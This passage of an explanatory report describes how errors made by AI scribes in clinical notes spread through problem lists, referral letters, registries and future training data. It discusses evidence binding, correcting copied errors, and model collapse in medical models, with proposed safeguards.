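Using both evidence binding and signature binding would have made every fault easier to investigate. It would have prevented few more faults than evidence binding alone, because a signature mainly adds the name of the person who accepted the evidence.

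### How a false entry spreads

The London patient's diabetes diagnosis had spread beyond the summary by the time he heard of it. An error in a clinical note can spread the same way, as the emergency physician John Lee argued at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. *AI in Clinical Practice*, the slides for his talk, traces an AI scribe's error from the note to the patient's problem list, then to a disease registry and the hospital's analytics database. An AI then summarizes the earlier notes and treats the error as confirmed history, which Lee calls "laundered history". His argument describes how the systems connect but doesn't measure how often this happens.

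Another speaker at the workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, gave an example of an error that could spread this way. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". It is unclear from Yazdany's slides whether the sentence reached the signed note. A signed note with such an error would contradict the medication list, and a doctor at another hospital might trust the note because it appears to give the specialist's plan.

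Copying can also make an error look better supported than it is. Suppose a clinician signs the metformin order together with the unjustified diagnosis of stage 4 chronic kidney disease. A month later, an AI-written referral includes the diagnosis, and a heart specialist repeats it in her reply. Her letter goes back to the first practice, where another AI tool summarises it. The record now contains three documents that mention kidney disease, all based on one blood test taken while the patient was dehydrated.

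A program that checks the next draft for evidence will find the specialist's letter. The letter is genuine, belongs to the right patient and states the diagnosis, so every hash will match and the claim will appear fully supported. To catch the error, the program has to trace the letter's sources back to the original result. A hospital could therefore require the evidence for a diagnosis to include the original laboratory results, images or examination findings, not just another document's summary of them. For chronic kidney disease, the program would look for abnormal results at least three months apart and find only one abnormal result.

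Such a chain breaks whenever a letter arrives from an organisation that doesn't keep evidence lists. The receiving software should then treat the diagnosis as another clinician's report, not as independent confirmation. An AIAST label would show readers that an AI had contributed to the text, but not that the blood test was missing. For example, the label on the London entry helped the patient find where the diagnosis came from, but did not keep him off the screening list.

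Corrections also have to reach copies of the wrong data. Some patients affected by the QRISK2 fault had moved to practices that used other software, so the national health information centre planned to trace them and send each new practice the patient's NHS number, old score and recalculated score. This was possible because a risk score is a structured field that TPP could search for. Finding every letter that paraphrased "continue tacrolimus" would be much harder. Evidence lists would at least let the hospital find the copies within its own system and notify the organisations that had received them.

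#### Training new models on old errors

False entries might also affect future AI models, since developers can train them on hospital records. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes that medical models could deteriorate if developers repeatedly train them on records that earlier models wrote. The idea builds on "model collapse", which researchers have demonstrated outside medicine. A model trained on another model's output reproduces common patterns better than rare ones, and over several generations the rare ones disappear. In medicine, these could include unusual diseases and atypical symptoms.

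Shih gives a thought experiment about a cancer scan. A future model copies the measurement of a suspicious spot correctly but describes the spot as normal activity, because normal findings are more common in its training data. The accurate number makes the false interpretation more convincing. Shih calls the clinical effects speculative and says nobody has yet observed them at scale.

The effect is probably weaker in hospitals than in the experiments on model collapse. Patients still have blood tests, scans and biopsies, which add information that no language model wrote, and clinicians correct some drafts before developers train on them. A scribe that repeats the same mistake in thousands of notes is more likely to change a model noticeably than one false diagnosis among millions of records, particularly if clinicians rarely notice the mistake. The emergency department trial found this kind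 of mistake in wrongly expanded abbreviations.

Shih recommends putting a cryptographic mark on every AI-assisted entry so that developers can exclude these entries from training data. Shih also recommends keeping a protected collection of records that clinicians wrote without generative AI. Shih acknowledges that the mark would not show whether an entry is true. Excluding all marked entries would also discard notes that clinicians had carefully corrected, and as more clinicians use AI scribes, the remaining records would increasingly come from those who don't. Developers could keep more of the data if each entry recorded the AI's draft, the clinician's changes and the evidence for the final text. They could then train only on entries whose claims still match their original sources.
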